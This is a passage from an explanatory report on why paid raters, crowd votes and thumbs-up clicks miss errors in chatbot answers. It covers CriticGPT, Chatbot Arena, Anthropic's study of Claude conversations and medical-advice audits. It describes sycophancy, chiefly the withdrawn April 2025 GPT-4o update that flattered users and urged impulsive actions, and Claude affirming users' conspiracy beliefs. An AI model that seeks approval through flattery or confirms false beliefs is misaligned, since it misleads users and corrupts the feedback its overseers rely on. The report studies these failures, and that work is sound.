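*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a larger experiment on how presentation affects investors' judgements. In it, 285 Americans read advice in the style of an AI, a professional or an online community, and the named source varied separately. The facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning were the same in every style. Participants rated how misleading and financially risky the advice seemed, its quality, and whether they would rely on it. Any consistent difference between the styles must come from presentation, which the comparison of personalities couldn't establish. The experiment can't show whether people notice bad advice, because no version was less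 correct than another. Adding versions with a wrong figure in each style would measure that.

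## Errors in answers that paid raters and public voters approved

The ratings that investors gave in Takayanagi and colleagues' laboratory had no effect outside it, but developers train chatbots on paid raters' scores and some websites rank models by public votes. Researchers have rechecked only a small share of either the scores or the votes.

### Known bugs that paid reviewers missed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested contractors from the pool that the company used to train ChatGPT. To get code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that a language model looking for faults missed the bug at least once in three tries, although the researchers didn't enforce this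 strictly.

Other contractors then reviewed the code and wrote down its problems. They reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, compared with a little over four minutes per pair of answers in Kabir and colleagues' test.

The human reviewers caught far fewer of the bugs than either ChatGPT, which was told to find faults, or CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues chart the catch rates and call the difference substantial, but the body of the paper gives no percentages. They think the main reason is that the human reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers accept that some people could surely beat the models, but they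 describe these reviewers as representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI was using.

One example comes from Perry and colleagues' security experiment, in which a program had to open only files inside one directory. GPT-4 wrote code that checked whether the file's path started with the name of the permitted directory. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a similarly named directory could pass this check.

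Every answer in the main test contained an inserted bug, so the result measures how often errors were overlooked and can't show how often ChatGPT's own code was wrong. The inserted bugs were harder to find, and more severe on average, than a second set of errors that contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's real answers. That comparison is somewhat circular, because an error that somebody has already caught is bound to look easier to catch. Neither set includes the real errors that everyone missed.

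The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial objections than the human reviewers did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. They wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

### Answers that a contractor had marked "flawless"

The same researchers ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". CriticGPT had learned to criticise code, but most of these answers were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.

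The 24% is the share with a serious problem among only those "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged. McAleese and colleagues don't say in the body of the paper what share it flagged. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers and the rest were fine, 6% of all the "flawless" answers would have had a serious problem. If it flagged three-quarters, the figure would be 18%. CriticGPT probably also missed some problems, which would make the true share higher, but contractors may have accepted some wrong objections because the critiques sounded confident, which would make it lower.

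In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless. This figure comes closer to estimating how often well-rated answers are wrong, since CriticGPT did not choose the answers. But the second contractors had the same limits as the first. If they noticed only half of the serious problems, the true share would be about 12%. Some of them may instead have been too harsh, which would make the true share lower.

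Part of the fourfold difference between 6% and 24% must come from selection, since an answer that CriticGPT objects to is more likely to be faulty in the first place. The critiques therefore explain only some of the increase in problems found. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to give contractors the same flagged answers without the critiques.

The test also covered training data for 2024 models, and "a problem that lowered the rating" isn't necessarily a factual error. Even so, the critic model identified hundreds of errors in answers that a paid rater had called flawless.

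### Wrong answers that people passed as right, by difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether people can safely relax with easy questions and be careful only with hard ones. It covers 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models answered five kinds of questions: additions, anagrams, questions about the largest city within some distance of another, science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable.

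The researchers gave every question a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it. They recruited online participants, mostly without special expertise, to judge models' answers as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", meaning the model refused or otherwise didn't answer. Participants could also say they were unsure.

The only questions on which people rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Zhou and colleagues explain that these are simple to verify. Someone who sees the letters "ngiotuq" may struggle to find the word but can check the answer "quoting" in seconds. Checking the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, would take a map and population figures. So the difficulty of checking an answer matters, and it can differ greatly from the difficulty of producing one.

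Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject answers to them more often, even though the models made more mistakes on them. Outside those two categories, even easy questions weren't safe, because the models still made some errors and people still missed them.

According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, people typically took between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers for right ones. Zhou and colleagues' own description is less clear. They refer to how often, among answers that weren't avoidant, people believed a wrong output was correct, which could mean a share of all those answers, not just the wrong ones. If half of them were wrong and 20% were both wrong and accepted, people would have overlooked 40% of the errors. The 10% to 40% range is therefore a rough guide and may be too low.

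The newer models, which developers had adjusted with human feedback or similar methods, gave more correct answers than the older ones. They also gave more incorrect answers, because they avoided questions much less often. Avoidance almost disappeared with GPT-4. People can mistake a plausible wrong answer for a correct one, but not "I don't know", so replacing refusals with plausible wrong answers gave them more chances to be misled. How much of this comes from training on people's ratings is a separate question. The study excludes models that use tools or longer reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for the models of 2026.

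### How public votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a free website where anyone can compare two models. A visitor types a question and sees two answers, labelled only A and B. They can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents voters from favouring a model for its reputation. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast roughly 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of more than three million.

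Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site converts the votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score. If model A's score is *a* and model B's is *b*, then

probability that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1.1 points raises the chance to 75%. The site's software looks for the scores that best fit all the recorded votes, so it can compare models that have never been paired. If A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. The site also calculates a margin of error for each score, and a model loses a place in the ranking only to models whose scores are clearly higher.

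This calculation counts each vote only as a win, a loss or a tie, so a false answer that a voter prefers raises a model's score as much as a true one would.

### Crowd votes compared with fact-checkers' votes

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes on 160 randomly chosen contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two much weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students acted as experts. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and the researchers asked them to check the facts carefully with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per contest. The crowd agreed with an expert in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. Chiang and colleagues call this a high rate and say it validates the "decent quality" of the votes.

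But GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests, whoever judged them. Two judges who nearly always choose the stronger model will often agree even if neither has read the answers. The table compares the published agreement with a rough estimate of how often the judges would have agreed if their choices had been unrelated. The estimate is based on each judge's win rate for GPT-4-Turbo and ignores ties, so it may be a little high.

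| Judges compared | Against Llama-2-13B | If unrelated | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

On the Llama contests, the crowd agreed with the first expert no more often than expected by chance. In the other comparisons, agreement was above chance, but mostly not by much. The published agreement rates are therefore weaker evidence that individual votes are careful than they first appear.

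The experts disagreed with each other in 10% to 20% of cases, mostly because some questions had no right answer. Chiang and colleagues put the remaining gap between crowd and experts at 5 to 10 percentage points and attribute it mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap was about 14 points in the Llama half of the test and only one point in the GPT-3.5 half, where the crowd agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

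The ranking can still be sound when individual votes are poor, because careless mistakes in favor of either model partly cancel out over thousands of votes. The crowd and the experts all put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead, the experts by a wider margin. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd gave it 81.2% of the wins and the experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd gave it 76.3% and the experts 82.5% and 89.4%.

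Expert votes might change the order of models of similar quality. In the votes of the crowd and the first expert, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than Llama-2-13B against their common opponent. In the second expert's votes it did slightly worse, but by only a few contests, which could easily be chance. A test with closely matched models would be more informative about the top of a leaderboard, where small differences decide the ranking.

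None of these figures measures how often the winning answers were wrong. The experts looked up the facts, but Chiang and colleagues report only which answers the experts preferred, and an expert may prefer an answer with one mistake to an answer with three. Chiang and colleagues also say that their voters are probably mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and that the votes don't cover safety.

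### Votes for citations that don't support the text

Web links in an answer give voters something to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a search section to Chatbot Arena to collect votes on such answers. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models that search the web.

To find out what voters liked, the researchers added features of the answers, such as the difference in length between the two, to the Bradley–Terry model. They then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning, after allowing for the strength of the two chatbots. Voters favoured longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209), where a positive coefficient means that more of the feature goes with more wins.

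The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the text. A language model split each answer into separate claims, read the web page cited for each one, and labelled whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Because this was expensive, they checked only about 800 conversations.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. For two evenly matched models, a one-unit lead in either would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Irrelevant citations were therefore associated with almost as much approval as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because voters caught some of them or because there were too few to measure an effect.

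Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters may be reacting to the mere presence of citations. This seems likely, and it makes misgrounded citations like those from the legal research tools more worrying. But some of the answers with irrelevant links may still have been correct and deserved their votes. The researchers stress that their analysis shows only correlations. An answer with many links may also come from a model that searched more widely and found better material.

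With the number of citations held constant, voters also slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found plausible reasons for these preferences. Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about the news. In one example about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

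A ranking site could use the same calculation to remove the estimated effect of length or citations from each model's score. Whether it should depends on why voters like those features. On factual look-ups, the coefficient for length was 0.156, less than half its overall value. Voters seem, reasonably, to have wanted short answers to short questions and longer ones when they asked for analysis. A correction that treated all extra length as padding would penalise some answers for being thorough.

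### What a vote measures besides accuracy

The best defence of public votes is that most of the questions have no single correct answer. Miroyan and colleagues classed only 19.3% of the prompts in their search section as factual look-ups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations, analysis or creative writing. The researchers don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, and they argue that only the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted from it. When three experts judged 100 of the contests, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random choices would agree half the time. Some of the disagreement comes from different needs rather than voter error.

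Voters also seem to reward factual quality to some extent. The researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary section of the site with and without web search, hiding the inline citations so that they couldn't influence the vote. Overall, neither version won significantly more often, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on factual look-ups. Its answers typically had more precise dates, names and statistics. This precision may reflect better information, although a made-up statistic can look just as precise.

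Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 random conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and chose between their answers. Most of the conversations were requests for recommendations, emotional questions, or general questions about politics or morals. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error.

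Nine out of 12 is 75%, but with so few responses the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The rule was also strict. The researchers spent up to 30 minutes looking for a reputable source for each claim, treated the claim as probably unsubstantiated if they found none, and counted a response if even one of its claims failed. Most of the errors were believable, such as slightly wrong figures or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Some were wrong statistics that reputable publications had repeated. Two errors were about health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the United States.

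In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. This is direct evidence that it happens, but two cases are too few to establish how often. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that training on such choices could make a model less truthful without the users knowing.

Users' knowledge and beliefs made a large difference. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. This user's firm opinion would lead them to vote against accurate answers however carefully they read them.

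The dataset also records what people said they wanted, which a choice between two answers doesn't show. When the 1,500 respondents described in their own words how an AI system should behave, nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, 23% asked for it to be helpful and friendly, and 22% asked for politeness. So people do value other things, as the defence of votes holds, but many put accuracy first. They also meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted facts that they thought political correctness was suppressing.

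The defence is also weaker when a site combines all the votes into one score. Suppose a fifth of the questions are factual, and a model loses 60% of those contests because it makes more mistakes than its rival. If it wins 55% of the other contests because its style is more pleasant, it wins 52% overall and ranks higher. It would still be the worse model to ask about a drug or a tax rule, even if every voter had chosen sensibly.

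## Thumbs-up ratings in everyday chatbot use

Visitors to a ranking site are there to judge answers. People who use ChatGPT or Claude for their own purposes can also rate an answer by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The click shows whether they liked the answer at that moment, but not whether they were reacting to its accuracy or its tone, or whether they had checked anything.

Rating a chatbot conversation is optional, so people may mostly rate the ones that went unusually well or badly, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*. The study, led by a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of them had a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't give the share of users who leave ratings. That share can't be worked out from the sample either, because the researchers took about 42,857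 rated conversations from every full month, however many there were. It is probably small, since rating takes an extra click and gives the user little in return.

### How Anthropic classified Claude conversations

The main part of the study covers about 1.5 million ordinary conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs (*reality distortion*), replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's (*value judgement distortion*), or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and act against their own values (*action distortion*).

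To protect users' privacy, language models analysed the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded each one from "none" to "severe" on every type of distortion. It also wrote short descriptions, which the software grouped and summarised so the researchers could study patterns without opening the conversations.

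Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic's summary. Claude had typically told users they were right about something implausible, such as that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. It less often made up false claims itself. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health, but under 1% on software development.

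These figures are not error rates. The classifier's instructions exclude incorrect code and wrong calculations, so a conversation full of the mistakes that Kabir and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's programming answers could be graded "none". A conversation can also count against Claude when the advice is sound. In one test exchange that the researchers wrote with Claude's help, a parent asks whether to give in to a toddler who is screaming because the television is off. Both sample replies recommend holding firm. The researchers' grading model marked one as supporting distortion because it gives orders, while the other reminds the parent that they know their child best.

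### Approval of the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on the rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall. The paper's text gives only the direction of the difference, but it can't be large because the overall rate is about 80%. Even if users had approved every flagged conversation, a thumbs-up would make a conversation only about a quarter more likely to be flagged.

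Part of the difference may come from the classifier, which is instructed to grade reality distortion lower when the user pushes back and to reserve "severe" for conversations in which the user hardly objects. Users who argue with Claude are probably also more likely to click thumbs-down. Conversations graded as more distorted would therefore get better ratings as a group even if nobody preferred distorted answers.

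Timing could also contribute to the higher approval of flagged conversations. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. If all the flagged conversations had come from June to October 2025 and users had rated them like any others, their approval rate would have been about three points above the baseline. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area but don't describe a month-by-month comparison.

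The researchers caution mainly that they can't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. The safest reading is that people didn't generally mark these conversations down, which is still a problem for a company that uses ratings to find bad answers.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model, another name for the reward model used in training, would favour distorting replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distortion, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to pick the best. This didn't change the share of distorting replies much. The preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favour distorting replies as users apparently did.

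### Ratings from people who had already acted

The most useful comparison covers conversations that seem to have affected the user, who reported acting on what Claude said or changing their beliefs because of it. The researchers looked for such reports in both the ordinary and the rated conversations.

| What the user's messages suggested | Share of ordinary conversations | Thumbs-up rate among rated conversations |
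|---|---|---|
| They had come to believe something false | 0.048% | Above the baseline |
| They had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Substantially below the baseline |
| They had adopted a moral judgement and later disowned it | None found | Substantially below the baseline |

The first two shares are about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. People in the first group had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. People in the second group had typically sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had written, and it went badly. They came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

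The classifier read only the part of each conversation before the rating, so users who regretted a message had already seen the result when they rated Claude. Their ratings are therefore close to the hindsight ratings that researchers have collected in laboratory experiments. Acting on an answer lowers its rating only if the person finds out that it was wrong. Approval fell among the users who regretted a message, as it did among Liang and colleagues' shoppers. Users who had adopted a false belief had often acted on it too, but they hadn't recognised the mistake, and their approval stayed high.

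The way the groups are defined exaggerates this contrast. A conversation counts in the third group only if the user expresses regret or discomfort, and regret is also a common sign in the second, so low ratings are expected in both. One sign that qualifies a conversation for the first group is the user thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and such a user is likely to click thumbs-up. The evidence for the third group's low rating is also weak. The researchers found no examples of this group while developing its classifier and none among the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, so there were probably very few among the rated ones.

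### What the conversations leave out

A person who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to return and say so, and if they start a new conversation, the study doesn't link it to the old one. Someone who waits too long to see a doctor or misses a tax deadline would normally appear in the data only as a satisfied user. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their rates of actual harm as lower bounds.

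The classifier also makes mistakes. A person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same grade in 74% of the 350 cases. It was within one grade in 96%, but on a four-point scale, a one-grade error can mean rating a moderate case as mild. The first filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have flagged as moderate or severe. The researchers checked the classifiers that detect actual harm on only a handful of examples.

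A more basic problem is that one Claude model judged what other Claude models had said. To count a belief as false, Opus 4.5 had to recognise that it was false, and it was instructed to use its best judgement without researching every claim exhaustively. That works for claims about secret plots and miracle cures. But if Claude gave a plausible but outdated rule about drug doses or pensions, and Opus 4.5 believed the same rule, neither the user nor Opus 4.5 would notice the error.

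The rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. In August 2025, about 1% of rated conversations showed signs of a newly adopted false belief, compared with 0.048% of ordinary conversations in December 2025. The comparison is rough because the months and models differ, but approval rates among raters may be a poor guide to what users who left no rating thought.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

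In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. In the fuller of its two posts about the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so those clicks counted directly in the scores the model was trained to raise.

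Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In a small trial with real users (an A/B test), people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

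The trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, so a reply that won approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't say which of these revealed the problem. Users' reactions may have contributed, even though their ratings had earlier helped to hide it.

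OpenAI observed the test results, the testers' remarks and the behaviour after release, though it published no figures for any of them, but it inferred the cause. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the later post, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", says each change may have contributed, and says it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this, and it didn't count how many answers were false or harmful. The case is good evidence that a model can pass a trial based on approval and its maker can still want to withdraw it, but it doesn't establish how much of the fault came from the thumbs ratings.

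OpenAI afterwards promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure that.

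### Later messages as a delayed check

Users sometimes correct a chatbot, complain, or rephrase the same question. These messages could serve as a delayed check on the earlier answer, without anyone having to click a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 public conversations and found feedback in more than half of the messages at later points. Using such feedback to improve a model gave mixed results, and the paper describes the feedback as noisy.

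Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is better than its reputation. They used a language model to find negative feedback in public conversations, including rephrased questions, corrections and requests for clarification. A second model judged that only 47.9% of this feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest reflects personal wishes. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a mistake in the first answer. Counting every complaint as an error would therefore overstate errors considerably. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the second model's decisions in a sample of 165.

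The researchers then had two models revise 1,000 of the original answers, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. So the feedback contained information the models often couldn't infer without it.

However, a model can resolve a complaint without correcting an error, because the user may be wrong. The PRISM user who dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda would also count as correcting the model. To get answers with known errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert them into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and write the feedback. Feedback helped with these answers too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

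Another language model graded whether each revision had succeeded. Its grades agreed well with human annotations on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81), but agreement was not far above chance on the real conversations (0.24). The improvements on real complaints are therefore much less certain than the percentages suggest.

The low agreement also weakens the paper's most striking result, that automated judges overlook real corrections. The researchers selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to judge which revision was better. For real complaints, it chose the fixed revision in 34% of cases when the larger model had written the revisions and 54% when the smaller one had. In some of the remaining cases, the judge may have been right and the label wrong. For the planted errors, where the labels are more reliable, it chose the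 fixed revision in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively. It still missed many corrections, which matters because developers increasingly use models instead of people to compare answers.

Neither study matched complaints with earlier thumbs-up clicks, which would show how often people later reject an answer they had approved. Companies have records of both, but outside researchers mostly use public collections of conversations, which Anthropic says lean towards casual use. Anthropic has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data through its privacy-preserving software in a pilot programme, and the same arrangement could be used to compare ratings with what users wrote later.

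## Why measured error rates differ so much

Published error rates for chatbot advice range from a few per cent to well over half. In Draelos and colleagues' audit, physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, while Saturn's paraplanner failed 57% of the answers about money. The graders of the sedation answers found some fault in nearly all of them. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the medical studies as inconsistent in their conclusions. Much of the spread comes from how researchers choose the questions, judge the answers and count the errors, though chatbots also vary and some subjects are harder than others.

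### One set of answers, four error rates

In a hypothetical check of 200 answers from one chatbot, experts find 10 that are dangerous, 40 others that contain a substantive error, 60 more that are correct but omit something useful, and 90 that have no fault.

| What the researchers count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Answers with a substantive error, including the dangerous ones | 50 of 200 | 25% |
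| Answers with any fault, including omissions | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Dangerous answers among the 20 that looked most suspicious | 10 of 20 | 50% |

All four rates are correct, and they describe the same chatbot on the same day. The last rate assumes that reviewers picked only 20 answers to examine closely, including all ten dangerous ones. If they had picked 40, the rate would have been 25%, so it depends partly on how many answers they picked.

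### Where the questions come from

Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies from an October 2023 search of medical databases. Researchers most often took their questions from experts' opinions (43 studies), professional societies' websites (28) or clinical guidelines (24). At most 20 studies used questions that patients had posted online, and 37 didn't explain where the questions came from.

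Some researchers get their test questions from chatbots. Gül, Erdemir and colleagues (2024), in *How artificial intelligence can provide information about subdural hematoma*, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Bard for the 100 most frequently asked questions about this kind of bleeding around the brain. They removed duplicates and put 100 questions to the same three chatbots. *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns* used 40 questions about cancer treatment that ChatGPT and Gemini had supplied in the same way. A chatbot's list may not match what people actually ask. Its questions are also likely to be clear and complete, whereas the people in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out important symptoms. I expect such audits to find fewer errors than real patients meet, but neither study tested this.

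Researchers also select which real questions to test. Uçar and colleagues chose their 20 Quora questions to cover the main aspects of rosacea without repeating one another. This is sensible if the aim is to cover the subject, but it gives a question that thousands of people ask no more weight than one that hardly anybody asks.

Tiller and colleagues used prompts that Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes as "designed to strain models toward misinformation or contraindicated advice". Nobody knows how much this raised the rate of problematic answers they measured, because they didn't also ask the chatbots neutral versions of the same questions.

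The mix of easy and hard questions can change the overall error rate even if every answer stays the same. Saturn's pass rate was 43% overall, 54% on simple questions and 12% on harder ones, so about three-quarters of the questions were simple if those two groups cover them all. With an even split, the failure rate would have been 67% instead of 57%, and with only simple questions it would have been 46%.

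### Where graders draw the line

In 89 of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, the investigators judged the answers without citing any reference standard. Only 21 studies used clinical guidelines. A guideline lets other people check the graders' decisions, although graders still have to decide how much an answer may omit.

Studies differ in their grading scales as well as their standards. Pal, Wangmo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*, reviewed 44 studies of medical information for patients and the public. In one study, graders sorted answers into "appropriate" and "inappropriate". In another, they used a scale from 0 for harmful to 4 for excellent, and in a third, from −3 for unvalidated and potentially harmful to 2 for correct and complete. A correct but incomplete answer might be "appropriate" in the first study and fall short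 of full marks in the third. Pal and colleagues conclude that the answers were reasonably accurate, but the studies judged accuracy in many different ways. Most relied on health professionals' own judgement, and only three of the 44 involved patients.

How strict the threshold for an error should be depends on how the figure will be used. Someone assessing the risk of harm needs the share of dangerous answers. A hospital that plans to have staff correct every draft needs the share with any fault, because each fault takes time to fix. Readers can be misled when a report calls both figures "the error rate".

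Composite scores hide the threshold for counting an answer as wrong. Gül and colleagues scored "reliability" partly with four criteria from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. A text earns one point each for naming its authors, listing its sources, disclosing funding and conflicts of interest, and giving its dates. A false answer that did all four would get full marks on these criteria. Perplexity scored best on them and Bard scored best on a separate scale of general quality, but the researchers didn't measure the accuracy of either chatbot's answers.

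*Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT* reports scores for information about appendicitis on a scale from 16 to 80. Bard averaged 62.3 and Claude-2 averaged 51.3. Bard's score is 78% of the maximum but only 72% of the way up the scale, because the scale starts at 16. Neither percentage is the share of Bard's statements that were correct. For the same reason, the overall scores from Which? can't be converted into error rates.

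### Answers, statements and citations

Suppose each of the 200 invented answers makes ten statements, and each of the 50 answers with a substantive error has only one wrong statement. Then 25% of the answers are wrong but only 2.5% of the statements are. If a chatbot wrote longer answers with the same share of wrong statements, more of its answers would contain an error, which partly explains Westlaw's poor result in Magesh and colleagues' test.

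Measured rates also differ because some count cases with errors and others count the errors themselves. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, an article about an early version of the NOHARM benchmark, reports that the weakest models made potentially harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases and more than 40 severe errors per 100 cases. If both figures belong to the same model, it averaged about two severe errors in each case that had any, so the second figure is nearly twice the first even though both describe the same performance.

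Error rates for citations also depend on how many references a chatbot gives. Uçar and colleagues asked each chatbot for its sources after it had answered, then searched by hand for all 298 references. ChatGPT-5.2 had given 152 for its 20 answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given 43. If each chatbot had spread its references evenly across its answers and invented one in ten, about 55% of ChatGPT's answers would have included at least one invented reference, compared with about 20% of Claude's. Their error rates would be the same per reference, but ChatGPT's would be much higher per answer.

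News reports and summaries sometimes accidentally change what a figure measures. Deccan Herald's *Medical information presented by chatbots inaccurate, incomplete* gives 40% as the average completeness score for references in Tiller and colleagues' audit. ScienceUpFirst's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* misreports this as accurate, error-free references "in only 40% of cases". This greatly overstates the chatbots' accuracy, because none of them gave a fully accurate list. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* makes the same mistake as the Philadelphia Inquirer, calling one in five of the wrong answers dangerous when the figure is one in five of all answers.

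### Rates from a selected group

Andrikyan and colleagues' 22% resembles the 50% in the invented example because it describes only the 20 doubtful answers that the researchers picked out of 500.

The topics a test covers can also affect its error rate. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, but that rate covers only two conditions, both of which develop gradually. Including the 128 answers about textbook emergencies, where it made no such mistakes, would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure measures how often the tool fails in emergencies generally, because that depends on how many of its users have a worsening asthma attack and how many have an obvious stroke.

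### Who grades the answers

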